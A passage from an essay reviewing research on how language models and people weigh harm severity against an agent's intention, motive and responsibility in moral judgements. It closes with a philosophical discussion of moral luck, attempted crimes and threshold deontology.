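A positive steering strength α should make the model respond more to context, and a negative α less. In 32 held-out dilemmas, stated consequences shifted the model's verdicts by about 8.9 points without steering, and each unit of α changed that shift by about 2.2 points, so an α of −4 would almost cancel it. Steering also worked for emotion and relationships, but it lowered the model's scores on general tests by 1 to 3 points.

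Steering may have changed the model's general willingness to break rules as well as its response to context. On the *basic* dilemmas, which had no added context, each unit of α still made the model 2.0 to 2.8 points more likely to break the rule.

### Making the crime worse

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests severity more directly, using scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime and could report it. The crime is an assault, a burglary or a fraud, at one of four levels of severity. The assaults range from a shove in a hallway to a beating that breaks bones, and the frauds from $20 to $20,000. The offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness.

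The researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. They gave 1,296 prompts to six models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

All six models favoured reporting more often when the crime was worse, and less often when the offender was closer to the witness. On average, they said more than 90 per cent of the time that reporting was right and that they would do it. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and these predictions varied much more with severity and closeness. When a best friend burgled a house, for example, o3-mini said that reporting was right but that loyalty would stop people from doing it.

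The models' own decisions therefore resembled their answers about what is right more than their predictions of what people do. Severity may still matter a lot to their view of what is right, because a rate already above 90 per cent has little room to rise.

Four people judged 80 of the scenarios as a check on the models' predictions. The models ranked the cases in nearly the same order as the people did, but the reporting rates differed by more than 20 points on average. The check is weak because the people judged whether each crime *should* be reported, while the models predicted what people actually do.

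As in the electric shock experiment, the more harmful acts here probably also involved worse intentions, and the acts themselves also differed. To isolate severity, a study could describe the same punch causing a bruise in one version and a fracture in the other.

### Everyday, sacrificial and medical dilemmas

Severity can also change a verdict in one kind of dilemma but not another. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 scenarios to ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In earlier studies, 1,675 Iranian bilinguals had judged the same scenarios.

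In the everyday scenarios, both models refused to keep money from a lost wallet, lie on a CV or have lunch with a judge to win a case. Most people refused too, although 48 per cent of those who answered in English would have gone to the lunch.

In the trolley dilemma, both models chose to flip the switch when they could push a man, flip a switch or do nothing. When the only choice was whether to push the man, both refused, but more than a third of the people who answered in Persian or English would have pushed him. The models rated torturing a kidnapper to find abducted children at 1 and 2 on a seven-point scale of how moral it was, while people's ratings ranged across the whole scale.

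The medical scenarios include two pairs that change how bad a harm is while keeping the choice the same. In all four scenarios, the judge is a hospital director whose son is seriously ill with COVID-19.

| Choice | Harm to others | People | ChatGPT 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the son off a ventilator, so that he dies | Five patients would otherwise die | 55.5% yes | Yes | Yes |
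| Take the son off a ventilator, so that he dies | Five patients would otherwise have painful lung inflammation | Mostly no | No | No |
| Move the son to another hospital to save him | Nurses catch the virus but would not die | Mostly yes | Yes | No |
| Move the son to another hospital to save him | Nurses catch the virus and could die | 47% yes | No | No |

In the first pair, both models accepted the son's death to prevent five deaths but not to prevent five painful illnesses. In the second pair, the danger to the nurses changed ChatGPT's answer, while Claude refused in both versions. These pairs are better evidence about severity than a comparison between the lost wallet and the ventilator, because those two cases differ in almost every respect.

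The evidence is still thin, because Barabadi and colleagues used the ordinary chat websites and report a single choice or rating per model for each question, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT would have moved the son in 55 or 100 per cent of repeated answers. They also compared the models with later versions. ChatGPT 5 made the same choices as ChatGPT 4 in 82.4 per cent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 70.6 per cent.

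### Irrelevant stories, emotions and answer labels

A model's verdict can shift as much as it did in these studies even when nothing morally relevant has changed. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short, unrelated stories before dilemmas from the same MoralChoice collection. Some stories described something pleasant, such as a picnic, and others something unpleasant, such as a foul smell. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models.

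Unpleasant stories generally made the models more likely to break moral rules. In Llama 3.2 3B, they reduced the probability of the moral option by more than 30 points, even in clear cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. But every kind of story, even a pleasant one, lowered that probability in this model. Unpleasant stories lowered it by at most about 10 points more than neutral ones did, so much of the drop seems to come from adding any story at all.

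GPT-4.1 was more stable. Unpleasant stories did not significantly change its answers in ambiguous dilemmas or in two tests of everyday conduct, compared with no story. The smaller models' results suggest that the hostages' screams in Contextual MoralChoice may have changed some models' answers partly because the text was unpleasant, rather than because it made the hostages' suffering seem more important.

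In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added the narrator's emotions to descriptions of actions. One narrator buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, and feels either joy or remorse. Seven models rated 4,678 disputed actions like this on a scale from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised Qwen3-8B's ratings by an average of 1.21 points, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. Both kinds of emotion changed GPT-5.1's and Gemini 3 Flash's ratings by less than a quarter of a point on average.

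In a second set of stories, the emotions sometimes changed which of two claims a model rated as more reasonable. For example, a speaker might expect a partner to buy dinner because it is their anniversary, or because the speaker has cheated on the partner. Negative emotions reversed the order in 20 per cent of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 3 per cent for GPT-5.1. Four people who rated 100 of the disputed actions showed no such general pattern. On average, they rated the actions slightly higher with either kind of emotion than without.

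Some changes of this kind are reasonable. Remorse *raised* the models' ratings, and it could be relevant because it suggests that the narrator knows the action may be wrong. An emotion can also be a motive, and motives are part of assessing the agent. A foul smell earlier in the day is neither evidence of what the narrator knows nor a motive for the choice.

Answer labels can also change a verdict, even though they have no moral meaning. After balancing the self-driving car stories, Oh and Demberg made small changes to the wording of the instructions and replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent of the four open models in this test, but it gave the same answer to all 16 versions of the prompt for only 12.6 per cent of the stories. Changing the labels alone reversed 19.8 per cent of its answers.

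Some of its preferences were much more stable than others. The next table shows the average share of stories in which rewording or relabelling changed the answer, for stories where the two groups differed in only one way.

| Difference between the groups | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| More or fewer people | 22% |
| Younger or older people | 59% |
| Women or men | 70% |

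This model responded more reliably to one aspect of severity, the number of people who die, than to age or gender. But swapping the labels of the two cases changed 73 per cent of its answers about the number of people, while most other changes affected 10 to 21 per cent.

Newer models can have similar problems, though reasoning sometimes reduces them. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (July 2026) splits a model's tendency to favour "yes" or "no" into several parts. One part, where 0 means no bias, was −0.32 in Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off. At the maximum reasoning setting it was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. But GPT-5.4 mini still had a bias of 0.12 on another part at its high reasoning setting.

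### Separating severity from wording

A model that responds to severity should change its verdict when the harm gets worse and keep it when only the wording changes. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses the second requirement as a test, in which a morally sensitive model should pick out much the same moral features in two prompts with the same morally relevant structure. A model could pass that test while ignoring severity, so a study of severity also needs to check whether the verdict changes when the harm gets worse.

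The next table gives invented probabilities that a model approves of running a red light to get an injured passenger to hospital.

| | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| Sprained wrist | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Severed artery | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The worse injury raises approval by 0.50 in both columns, and the vivid description raises it by 0.15 in both rows. A researcher who compared a plainly described wrist injury with a vividly described artery injury would find a difference of 0.65 and overstate the effect of severity. The 2024 clinic-queue tests of models have the same weakness because they used a single wording for each version.

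Another useful check is to mention a severe harm that the agent can't affect. The passenger could have a sprained wrist while the car radio reports a fatal fire in another city. If the fire raised approval as much as the severed artery did, the model would be responding to the mention of death rather than to what running the light would achieve.

The case of the driver who hits a cyclist on the way to hospital is another check. If a model simply gave more lenient verdicts on grimmer stories, it would assign the driver less blame when the cyclist's injury was worse.

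When a change in a question's format changes a language model's answer, the model's activations may still contain the right judgement. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), researchers negated questions or reversed what the answers stood for, then compared the model's stated verdicts with a judgement they found in its activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these changes lowered the accuracy of the stated verdicts by 0.127, but that of the judgement in the activations by only 0.024. Some sensitivity to format may therefore arise when the model turns a judgement into an answer.

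Researchers can also misread a model's activations. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Features that seemed to represent morality responded mostly to a moral word at the end of the prompt, and much less to what the story described.

A model that becomes more willing to harm one person to benefit others may not be giving more weight to the harm averted. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss dilemmas in pairs or groups of three. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. In dilemmas about directly harming someone, all six rated the harm as more acceptable after a discussion than alone, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

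Human groups also become more accepting of such harm, and an earlier study attributed this to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the models instead either gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people they were close to in the story. The lives at stake were the same before and after the discussion, so severity can't explain the change.

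The tests that varied the severity of the harm used models from 2025 or earlier. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark published in August, gives ten models dilemmas about harm and asks for either an urgent or a reflective decision. This resembles time pressure on the judge more than urgency of the harm itself.

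## How language models take the agent into account

A worse harm often changes a language model's verdict, but that doesn't tell us how much the agent's intention, motive or responsibility counts. Early studies tested whether models responded to intention at all. For *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers, including 62 dilemmas about whether an act was permissible, and asked 25 people about each. GPT-4 came closest to people on the dilemmas but matched them only 42 per cent of the time, while random guessing among the three possible answers (yes, no and ambiguous) would have matched a third of the time. Newer models agreed with people more often than older ones did, but they gave different weights from people to features such as whether a harm was a means to the agent's goal or a side effect.

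*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 judge whether an agent intended a harm and whether the act was permissible. In one story, an architect's renovation of a park keeps residents from using it for a while. People and both models rated the harm as more intended, and the act as less permissible, when the harm was a means to the goal or would not have happened otherwise. The main experiment used only mild harms, because earlier work had found that severe harm "can overshadow other effects". This makes the effect of intention easier to study, but leaves out cases where severity might outweigh intention.

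Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, cite a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues as evidence that models' answers vary less than people's and exaggerate the majority view. Such a model could match people's average verdict without matching the reasons behind it.

### The same verdict with kinder motives

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) tested whether models that agree with people about someone's character also agree about that person's motives. In their story, Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Respondents rated Bauer's motives and Bauer's standing on 16 good traits, such as honesty and loyalty,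 on scales from 1 to 6.

The human ratings came from two earlier samples. One group of 125 people read about the fraud as a recent event in their own team, and another 742 people read a version in which they heard about it some time later. Five models produced 200 sets of ratings for each version, each time answering as a person of a given age, gender and student status.

The models' average ratings of Bauer's character correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95 in the smaller sample and 0.75 to 0.94 in the larger one. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because each correlation compares only four averages, one for each thing Bauer could do. If a model's four averages were random noise, they would still correlate with people's at 0.90 or higher about one time in 20.

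A respondent could also score well while missing many of the distinctions people made. In the smaller sample, people's average character ratings were 2.70 for silence, 4.34 for telling the compliance department, 4.05 for the authorities and 3.38 for the newspaper. Someone who gave one low rating for silence and the same higher rating for every kind of report would reach a correlation of 0.84 with those averages. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated Bauer's character almost the same for staying silent (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08).

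A correlation also doesn't reflect how high the ratings are, so a model that rated everything a point too high would still correlate perfectly with people. Wu and Dreher tried another measure of similarity, but it was no better, since an imaginary respondent who answered 3.5 to everything scored as more similar to people than any of the five models did.

Wu and Dreher therefore relied more on how each rating changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The table shows these changes for the smaller sample and the matching model runs.

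| Rating of Bauer | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

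People and models agreed that reporting the fraud showed better character and a stronger sense of duty. Every model also judged that Bauer wanted to help others more when reporting than when staying silent, but people did not. People rated Bauer as more hostile for reporting, mostly because of their ratings when Bauer went to the newspaper. Their average hostility rating was 3.68 for going to the press and 2.06 for staying silent. The models' averages for going to the press ranged from 1.32 to 2.63.

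Hostility was also less closely tied to character in the models' ratings. Among people, each extra point of hostility went with a character rating about 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, after allowing for the other motives. In most of the models, the change ranged from 0.07 points lower to 0.01 points higher. The difference from people was statistically significant for every model except Gemini (p = 0.051). Part of this difference may come from how the models used the scales, since a model that rarely gives high hostility ratings leaves little variation to relate to character. When GPT-4o's answers were randomly sampled down to the size of the human samples, the difference was significant in only 59 per cent of draws.

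These results show how people's and models' average ratings can match for different reasons. Suppose a person and a model both rate Bauer's character at 4. The person is impressed by Bauer's sense of duty but suspects some spite, while the model's rating depends on duty and hardly at all on spite. If a new version of the story said that Bauer had long wanted to ruin Schmitt, the person's rating would fall and the model's might not.

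Wu and Dreher did not test such a version, since their respondents had to infer Bauer's motives. Respondents also rated motives and character together, so the ratings can't show which judgement came first. Alicke would point out that someone who already approves of Bauer may interpret his motives kindly for that reason.

The models' answers also varied little with the person they were meant to represent. An age difference of about 16 years, the gap between the two human samples, changed the models' average motive ratings by at most 0.22 points.

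### Side effects and intention in models

Models might also share the bias Knobe found in people, who call bad side effects intentional more readily than good ones. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested open models with 80 short stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a beneficial one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused their deaths intentionally.

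The researchers tested each model before and after *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for harmful side effects than for beneficial ones.

| Respondent | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
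| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the same stories, and the gap was 3.15. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning produces the bias. But the raw models may have been poor at answering rating questions, in which case they would show no gap regardless of what they had learned about intention.

The researchers also tried to remove the bias. A model processes text through a series of layers, each producing its own activations, and they replaced the activations at one layer of a fine-tuned model with those from its raw version. With the best choice of layer, the gap fell to zero in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in the 9B Gemma model. The same doubt applies to this result, because the replacement could have removed the bias or made the model worse at answering the question. Average accuracy on four general tests fell by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage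 points, which suggests that the models still worked, although Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness fell by almost 10 points.

The experiment compared good side effects with bad ones, so it doesn't show whether causing a death seems more intentional than causing a bruise. Still, it gives some reason to worry about asking a model what someone intended after telling it the outcome. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) suggests that we may want to hold models to a stricter standard than people when they judge intention, because most legal systems tie guilt closely to it.

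### Responsible for the illness, but still in line for the kidney

A model can also agree with people about responsibility but disagree about what should follow from it. Hosseini and colleagues adapted a human study in which two patients need the same kidney, and whoever misses out will probably die within a year. Patient B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly, and Patient A does none of these. B has harmed nobody else, so the case involves responsibility rather than malice. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran seven of them both with and without reasoning.

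In one set of stories, A gets the kidney because of B's behaviour. Respondents then rate from 1 to 5 how responsible B is for three things.

| B is responsible for | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The illness | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

Models with reasoning matched people at all three steps, and models without it gave slightly lower ratings for the illness and the lost kidney. People and models differed much more when they had to allocate the kidney themselves. In these stories, B has given up the habit and has the same prospects as A. About 68 per cent of people gave the kidney to A, compared with 9 per cent of answers from models with reasoning and 25 per cent from models without it. The models mostly chose to decide at random.

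Some stories also said that B could not easily have known the risk. This detail affected the models' ratings much more than people's. The next table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7. People's averages differed by at most 0.61 points between levels of knowledge, so the table shows them as one figure.

| Statement | Models: B knew the risk | Models: B could not easily have known | People: all levels of knowledge |
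|---|---|---|---|
| B was responsible for the behaviour | 6.38 | 3.87 | 5.95 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 | 5.17 |
| If A gets the kidney because of the behaviour, that is B's own fault | 3.82 | 1.45 | 4.84 |

When B knew the risk, the models rated B about as responsible for the kidney failure as people did, but a point lower on being at fault for missing out. They also rated using B's behaviour to decide as more unfair, averaging 5.61 compared with 3.90 for people across all levels of knowledge. The models' ratings therefore differed from people's mainly on what should follow from B's responsibility.

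People paid surprisingly little attention to what B knew, given that the agent's beliefs mattered more than anything else in Cushman's experiment. Perhaps they doubted that anyone could be unaware that smoking or heavy drinking is unhealthy, while the models answered as if B really was unaware. The models' answers fit the Path Model better, because under that model an agent who could not have foreseen a harm deserves little blame for it.

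Turning on reasoning raised the models' ratings of B's responsibility for the illness and for missing out, but it also raised the share of answers choosing random allocation from 81.5 to 88 per cent. In a separate run, Hosseini and colleagues examined the explanations in 279 cases where a model rated B highly responsible and still chose random allocation. Using a rough keyword search, they found that 97 per cent of the explanations mentioned B's responsibility and then cited fairness or equal treatment. The models' stated reasons therefore fit their choices, but may not reflect what produced them.

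The preference for random allocation was partly due to how the researchers asked. When they put each question in a fresh conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83 to 64 per cent. Changing the wording to "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" made little difference.

### When drinking decides who gets the kidney

Some models count a patient's drinking against them when choosing who should get a kidney. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 289 people and nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose between every possible pair of patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age before drinking but sometimes passed over a young heavy drinker who had also had cancer. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose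 the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health. In another experiment, models could flip a coin instead of choosing, but they rarely did.

Heavy drinking could count against a patient because the patient is to blame for the illness, or because a new kidney might do them less good. Hosseini and colleagues ruled out the second reason by giving both patients the same prospects, and most models then stopped favouring the patient with healthier habits. This suggests that the models in the earlier study used drinking mainly to predict how well the transplant would go. The comparison is rough, because the two studies mostly tested different models.

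The models' treatment of past crimes is harder to explain in this way. Dickerson and colleagues found that models often refused to trade off a patient's serious crimes against considerations such as dependent children, even where people were willing to. A criminal record does little to predict how long a kidney will last, so some models seem to consider what a patient has done to others.

### Testing severity against the agent

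No published study of current models appears to vary the severity of the harm independently of the agent's motive or intention, so the claim that severity outweighs the agent has not been directly tested in models. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* varies the severity of a crime and how close the offender is to the witness, but not why the offender acted. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated jurors choose between charges for intentional, reckless and negligent crimes. An expert scored the severity of each charge, and charges for more intentional crimes probably have higher severity scores.

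Hosseini and colleagues also repeated their experiment with treatments whose stakes differed. The models gave the treatment to the non-smoker in 16 per cent of answers about a kidney, 12 per cent about a lung cancer drug that could add up to ten weeks of life, and 23 per cent about a hip replacement. The differences weren't statistically significant, and a few models produced most of the increase for hips, so this is only weak evidence that responsibility counts for more when no life is at stake. Smoking also made complications after hip surgery more likely, which gave the models another reason to prefer the non-smoker.

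The test suggested earlier for people, based on Alicke's speeding driver, would also work for models. Researchers could combine the two motives with otherwise careful or careless driving and with four outcomes for the other motorist: no injury, a bruise, a broken leg or death. That makes 16 versions (2 × 2 × 4). The driving would be identical in all four outcomes, so that a worse injury didn't imply a worse choice. The main result would be:

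reduction = effect of motive after a bruise − effect of motive after a death

A positive number would mean that motive counts for less when the harm is severe.

The researchers would need many different stories, because repeating one story only makes the estimate for that story more precise. Suppose the reduction typically varies by about one point between stories. An estimate from a single story could easily be a point away from the average, even after 1,000 answers. With 40 stories, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.16 points (the standard error, 1 ÷ √40).

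Some stories should state the motive and others should leave the model to infer it. Wu and Dreher's models attributed less spite than people did to a doctor who went to the press. If a model also misses bad motives in other stories, a study could wrongly conclude that motive doesn't affect its judgements. Each question should also come in a new conversation, because earlier questions affected the answers about the kidney. Models often give the highest possible rating, so it would help to ask for a prison sentence in months as well.

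People would need to judge the same stories so that researchers could compare the reduction in models with that in people. A separate set of stories should be about preventing harm. In these, the driver could be taking an injured passenger to hospital, either out of concern or for a promised reward, and the injury could range from a sprained wrist to a severed artery. Motive could lose influence in only one of the two sets.

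## Is it a mistake to let severity outweigh the agent?

Experiments can show how much severity changes people's verdicts, but not whether it should. The answer may differ between harm already done and harm that can still be prevented. People who blame a driver more because a child died are reacting to something the driver did not know when setting out, whereas people who accept a driver running a red light because a passenger is bleeding are relying on a fact the driver could act on. An objection to the extra blame may therefore not apply to allowing the driver to run the light.

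### Control and luck

Two conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and the brakes fail. One driver rolls safely to a stop, while the other hits a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) uses a similar pair of drivers to explain a conflict in how people judge. It seems fair to judge people only for what depends on things under their control. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that someone pushed her, you stop blaming her. Yet many people would put more blame on the driver who hit the child, although neither driver controlled where the child was.

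Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this conflict famous in two articles published in 1976 and 1979. Nagel argued that judging only people's intentions doesn't avoid it, because luck affects intentions too. A man who collaborated with the Nazis might have led a harmless life if his employer had sent him to Argentina in 1929. Nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that make them timid or cruel. Nagel wrote that if we set aside everything people don't control, what remains to judge shrinks to an "extensionless point". So anyone who says that outcomes are irrelevant because people don't fully control them has to explain why the same argument doesn't rule out blame altogether.

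### What the child's death could change

Several philosophers, including Nicholas Rescher and Judith Jarvis Thomson, think that an outcome changes only what we know about the agent. We rarely know how determined a would-be murderer was, and success is some evidence of determination. If we knew everything about two agents' plans and found them identical, we would have no reason to judge the agents differently. David Enoch compares this to judging a basketball coach's choice of player for the last shot of a tied game. We can assess the choice by the odds at the time, whether or not the ball goes in.

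The experiments on accidents suggest that people mostly treat outcomes as evidence of negligence. Nobes and colleagues found that perceived negligence accounted for most of the outcome's effect on blame, and Kneer and Machery found the same for the mothers who left their sons by the bath. But explaining a judgement doesn't show it is correct, and hindsight can make people misread the evidence.

Other philosophers say that an outcome changes what the agent owes. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel what Williams called "agent-regret", which a bystander would not feel, and perhaps to want to make amends. Susan Wolf argues that it is a virtue, like generosity, to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions beyond what justice demands. On this view, the driver who hit the child has a family to apologise to, but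 he is no more blameworthy than the driver who hit no one.

Darren Domsky objects that people judge the unlucky driver to be more blameworthy, as well as wanting that driver to feel worse. Kneer and Machery's results count against this, at least for people who compare the two cases. Most participants who saw both mothers blamed them equally, even though some punished them differently. People can evidently separate blame from other responses to a death. The result gives Wolf only limited support, though, because punishing a mother is different from expecting her to make amends.

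Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much someone is responsible *for* from how responsible they are. The driver who hit the child is responsible for an injury as well as for neglecting the brakes, but is no more blameworthy than the other driver. Some of Cushman's participants may have had this distinction in mind when they rated Jenny's blame, but a single rating can't show whether they blamed her for more things or thought her more blameworthy.

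Zimmerman applies the same reasoning to other kinds of luck. Suppose George shoots a man for insulting him. Georg would have done the same, but he is deaf and never hears the insult. Zimmerman thinks Georg is just as blameworthy as George, although Georg has done nothing. Many people would reject that conclusion, but anyone who denies that luck can ever affect blame will find it hard to avoid.

Some philosophers accept that luck can make people more blameworthy. Michael Moore argues that people feel more guilt when they cause harm, and more resentment towards others who do, because those who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Robert Hartman imagines three people who set out to commit murder. One sneezes and never fires, one fires but hits a passing bird, and one kills the victim. Only luck separates the one who sneezed from the one who hit the bird. If the one who sneezed is still less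 blameworthy, then luck could also make the killer the most blameworthy. Critics reply that the one who sneezed may be just as blameworthy as the other two.

Michael Otsuka argues that luck can affect how much blame people deserve only if they could have avoided blame entirely. On his view, a careful driver who kills a dog that runs into the road deserves no blame, but a reckless driver has taken a gamble and deserves more blame if it ends badly. Similarly, participants punished the homeowner Peter Garmess severely only if he seemed careless and someone died. But Otsuka's claim is about blame, and in those experiments the outcome had little or no effect on blame beyond what it suggested about carelessness. Moore's argument from guilt and resentment is also weaker if people assign equal blame when they compare cases. Moore could reply that comparing cases makes people's judgements consistent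 but not necessarily correct.

Whether severity should raise blame therefore depends on what the observer already knows. An observer who doesn't know how careful the driver was can reasonably treat a death as a sign of carelessness. But if the observer knows exactly how careful the driver was, justifying any further blame requires Moore's or Otsuka's view. Neither view is needed to think that the driver owes the family more.

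### Attempts and completed crimes

In the United States, attempted murder usually carries a lighter sentence than murder, even if the intended victim survived only because he tripped and the bullet missed. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why such an accident should reduce the punishment of someone who may be "equally dangerous and equally wicked". The Model Penal Code, a set of model laws for American states, sets the same punishment for many attempts as for the completed crimes, but not for attempts at the gravest crimes.

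One defence of lighter sentences for failed attempts is that people who fail may have been less committed to the crime. That makes sense for someone who gave up halfway, but not for someone who aimed, fired and missed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others defend lighter sentences on practical grounds, such as balancing deterrence against privacy. These grounds could justify the law without showing that people who fail are less blameworthy. The encyclopedia suggests that people may believe in moral luck partly because they mistake legal differences for moral ones.

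In 1989, the philosopher David Lewis compared the practice of punishing murder more severely than attempted murder to a lottery. Suppose that half of all shots fired with intent to kill succeed, and that murder brings 30 years in prison and attempted murder 10. Everyone who fires such a shot faces the same gamble, with an average sentence of 20 years, and in that sense they all receive the same punishment. But most people would be outraged if a judge tossed a coin to choose between 10 and 30 years. A defender of the practice has to explain why letting the bullet's path decide the sentence is fairer than tossing a coin.

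Compensation is easier to justify. A negligent driver who hits nobody pays no damages, while one who hits a cyclist may owe a large sum. The outcome matters here because someone has to bear the cyclist's losses, and it seems fairer for the careless driver to bear them than the cyclist. The driver can owe this money without being any more blameworthy than an equally careless driver who hit nobody.

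### The case for thresholds

Moore also wrote about harm that someone could still prevent. His *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), which became a chapter of his 1997 book *Placing Blame*, responded to an Israeli commission's report on the interrogation of terrorist suspects. As Alexander (2000) summarises it in *Deontology at the Threshold*, Moore's position is that one may not torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but may, and perhaps must, if enough lives are at risk. Psychologists have used this view, called threshold deontology, to describe how people judge, but Moore proposes it as an account of how people ought to act.

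The case for letting severity outweigh the agent rests on how unattractive the alternatives are. Someone who only counted lives would kill one innocent person to save two, while someone who never broke the rule against harming the innocent would let a hidden nuclear bomb kill a million people rather than torture one innocent person. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, many people think such a case shows that absolute rules must be wrong. If the rule instead gives way only when the harm at stake passes a threshold, one can reject both the killing and the million deaths.

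The threshold can also depend on which rule is broken. Under a *sliding scale*, it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than on a baby. Likewise, a much smaller emergency would justify running a red light on an empty road than would justify torture.

### One life short

Larry Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If saving 1,000 lives can justify torturing an innocent person, why not 900? Anthony Ellis argues in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* that there is no way to answer this. Torture is supposed to be wrong in itself, while saving lives matters because of its results, so no common scale shows when one outweighs the other.

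Alexander also describes strange results near the threshold. Suppose that at least 100 lives must be at stake to justify torturing an innocent person. A terrorist has hidden 99 hostages with a bomb, and will reveal where they are only if the police torture his innocent mother. With 99 lives at stake, the police may not torture her. But if they trick another man into going near the bomb, 100 people will be in danger. The police may then torture the mother, and everyone survives, including the man they tricked. By putting one more person in danger, the police seem to have made the torture permissible.

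A defender of thresholds can reply that the police should compare their whole plan with doing nothing. If they do nothing, 99 people die, whereas nobody dies if they trick the man and torture the mother. The plan therefore saves 99 lives, not 100, because the man was not going to die until the police put him in danger. This is one life short of the threshold, so the torture is still forbidden.

This reply is harder to defend in another of Alexander's cases. There are 100 hostages in different places, and the police begin to torture the mother. The terrorist reveals where one hostage is, and the police rescue that person. If they count only the 99 still in danger, they must stop, and the torture will have saved one life. If they also count the hostage already rescued, they may continue, because the torture as a whole will save 100. But then an officer who arrives after the first rescue may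 torture the mother to save 99 people, while one who faced 99 hostages from the start may not.

Moore answers the charge of arbitrariness in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) by arguing that the stronger obligation prevails both below and above the threshold, so the threshold is not a special exception to the rule. If, to use invented numbers, the duty not to torture had a strength of 100 and the duty to save each life a strength of 1, the duty not to torture would prevail by one unit with 99 lives at stake and lose by one unit with 101.

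I think this is the best reply to the objection, because it also explains why the exact number matters less than it seems. If the obligations are almost equally strong near the threshold, choosing the wrong one is only a small mistake. There may be a range of cases in which either choice is permissible. However, Moore has to compare the two obligations on one scale, which Ellis thinks is impossible. The theory may also become a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own wrongdoing. A defender can answer that breaking the rule wrongs the victim even when it is justified, so the police would owe the mother an apology even if they had saved a million people.

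Asking people where the threshold lies would not settle the question. In experiments by Ryazanov and colleagues, changing the story strongly affected ratings, so average answers about one story would be a poor guide to the right threshold in another.

### Motive and permission

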